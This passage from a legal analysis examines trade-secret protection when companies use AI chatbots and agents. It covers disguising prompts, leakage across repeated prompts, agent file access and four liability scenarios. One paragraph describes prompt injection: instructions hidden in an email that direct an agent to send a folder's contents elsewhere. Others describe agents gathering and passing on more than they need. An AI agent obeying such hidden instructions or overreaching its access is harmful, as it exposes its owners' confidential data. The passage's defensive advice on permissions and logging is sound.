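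This result is of limited use to the coating company. Grötzner and Tippe counted a risk as removed when the rewritten text could describe at least five real people, companies or projects, but a competitor can use furnace settings without knowing whose they are. The rewriting also needed a more powerful model than ordinary office computers can run, because smaller models did not reason well enough. Sending the original page to another hosted model for rewriting would expose the data the company was trying to protect. In technical prompts, where the answer depended on exact details such as a company's own error codes, Grötzner and Tippe found that users could have strong secrecy or a useful answer but not both.

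### Asking about the same numbers again

Disguising a prompt may work once but fail when the engineer comes back with the same problem. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what a provider could work out from a series of disguised prompts in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*. They invented 300 firms, including bakeries and machine shops, because real companies don't publish their unit costs. The imagined provider knew how the disguise worked, had typical prices and profit margins for each industry, and could tell which prompts came from the same firm. It succeeded if it estimated a product's profit margin to within five percentage points.

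Multiplying every price and cost by one secret number failed immediately, because the margin stays the same. A part that sells for $100 and costs $60 to make has a 40% margin, and so does one listed in the prompt at $300 and $180. Three other disguises worked much better in a single prompt. The provider did at most 4.4 percentage points better than if it had guessed from industry figures.

The provider recovered far more of the margins after 16 prompts about the same product, each disguised afresh. When the disguise replaced numbers but kept their order from smallest to largest, the share of margins recovered rose from 25.0% to 59.4%. With Preempt's published code and ε at 2, the share rose from 18.9% to 51.1%. Preempt's code protected the margins better with more noise, and with ε at 0.5 the increase was small and did not appear in every check. The published code also chose the range for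 each random replacement according to the true value, so the replacement could reveal roughly how large the original was.

Repeated prompts leak information because the provider can compare different altered versions of the same value. Suppose a program multiplies a secret price by a new random number between 0.1 and 10 for each prompt. If the provider sees $5,000, the real price could be anything from $500 to $50,000. If the next prompt shows $300 for the same item, the real price must also be between $30 and $3,000, which narrows the range to between $500 and $3,000. Li and colleagues proved that when the multiplier is drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale from a to b, the expected width of the remaining range, measured in logarithms, is 2 log(b/a)/(n + 1) after n prompts. With multipliers from 0.1 to 10, the top of the range is 100 times the bottom after one prompt, but typically only about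 1.7 times the bottom after 16.

Reusing one disguise avoids most of this. When Li and colleagues attacked the order-preserving disguise with a method suited to both cases, the provider recovered 53.9% of margins after 16 fresh disguises but only 24.4% when the firm kept using one. A reused disguise still reveals whatever it leaves unchanged, such as the margin in the multiplication example. Li and colleagues suggest that Preempt could save and reuse one replacement for each number, but they haven't tested this.

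The firms were synthetic, and a real provider might know more or less about its customers than the imagined one did. The coating company still should not tell a court that disguising each prompt kept its numbers safe, since an engineer adjusting a furnace asks about the same settings for weeks. Disguising the settings is best treated as an extra precaution on an account that already promises confidentiality. If the disguise partly fails, the information then reaches only a provider bound to protect it.

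### Agents that can open folders and accounts

An AI agent with access to a project folder or an email account chooses what to send. The *Airbnb* ruling suggests that a court may treat granting that access as submitting everything in the folder. Vinti and Choy conclude that companies now have to control what AI systems may retrieve, combine and transmit, as well as what employees type into them.

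Rockwell's engineers had to sign out each drawing they needed, whereas an AI agent with access to the whole shared drive can open any file on it. An agent that needs only the maintenance calendar could open the furnace settings while looking for it and copy them into a summary that the whole sales team reads. *Chatty Chatbots*, a note from the law firm Shumaker, warns that agents tend to gather and pass on more context than they need, and that shared memories turn "secrets into nonsecrets". The quoted phrase overstates the legal effect, because sharing a memory only among employees doesn't make the settings generally known. But such sharing does undermine the company's claim that it limited access to people who needed the information.

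Outsiders can also try to control the agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email or document the agent will read, such as an order to send a folder's contents to another address. A competitor that did this to get the coating settings would probably be using improper means, and the company could sue. But the competitor would ask why an agent that answered emails from strangers could also read the company's most valuable file. Nealon's *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue* advises examining agents' permissions and technical limits carefully. He wrote it after AI agents compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

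Many of the protections are cheap. The company can give the agent only the folders its task requires, make it ask a person before sending anything outside, and log the files it opens. Someone should also review the permissions periodically, because several agents together may have wider access than any one employee. Under Posner's test, it is hard to justify leaving the settings where every agent can read them, because moving them to a separate folder costs little.

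### Four situations

The argument for forfeiture starts from the rule in *Monsanto*, as most American courts probably would. How its other premises apply depends on the account, the contract and who decided to share the secret. In each situation, a rival has obtained the secret by bribery and argues that the owner had already forfeited it.

| Situation | Did the owner tell another party? | Was the provider free of any duty? | Was it the owner's own act? |
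|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on a business account with zero data retention | Doubtful, since the provider may use the text only to run the service | No | Yes |
| Founder on a free account with training switched off | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Employee who breaks an enforced ban by using a personal account | The provider has the text, but the employee supplied it | Probably | No |
| Agent on a business account with access to a shared drive | Only for files the agent read | No for the model's provider, but perhaps yes for connected services | Yes |

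A company should keep its trade secret protection if its engineer shared the data through a business account with a confidentiality clause and zero data retention. The main weakness in its claim is that zero retention has exceptions, so a rival may show that the provider stored more than the company believed. That alone shouldn't defeat the claim as long as the confidentiality clause applies. The result could change if the engineer used a personal account and managers knew that staff often did this.

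A court that follows *Trinidad* would probably find that the founder on the free account has lost protection. Switching off training is a real precaution, but it doesn't oblige the provider to keep the text confidential. The founder could cite *Fourtek*, as well as Posner's view that disclosing a secret to a few outsiders for a particular purpose itself creates a duty of confidentiality. But the machine shops in *Rockwell* had signed agreements, and the provider's standard terms make it hard to infer an unwritten promise. A small business can't afford every precaution Rockwell took, but choosing an account with a confidentiality clause isn't extravagant.

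The main weakness of this result is that it rewards a briber who learned nothing from the prompts. The founder would probably win if the prompts had left out the details that make the process valuable, because the provider would never have received the secret and the court would judge the founder's other precautions in the usual way.

If an employee shares confidential data with a chatbot despite a company ban, the company should keep its protection because it neither made nor accepted the disclosure. It will need to prove that it enforced the ban, with training records, records of blocked attempts and evidence of what happened to people who broke the rule. If emails showed that the employee's manager knew about the chatbot and welcomed the faster work, a court could treat the disclosure as the company's own.

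The company that connected an agent to its shared drive probably keeps its protection too, but this is the least predictable of the four cases. It chose to connect the drive, so it can't blame the agent for opening a file the agent had permission to open. The provider's contract covers what the agent sent to the model. But a rival can argue that a company isn't trying very hard to keep valuable settings secret if it stores them on a drive open to every employee and every agent. Because Posner thought judges should rarely decide such questions without a trial, the company might have to persuade a jury.

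The outcome of the case could depend on the agent's log. If the log showed that the agent had opened only the maintenance calendar, the company could say that the provider never received the settings. If it showed that the agent had sent the settings to a connected scheduling service with no duty of confidentiality, the company would be in much the same position as the founder, and would also have to explain why it allowed the connection.
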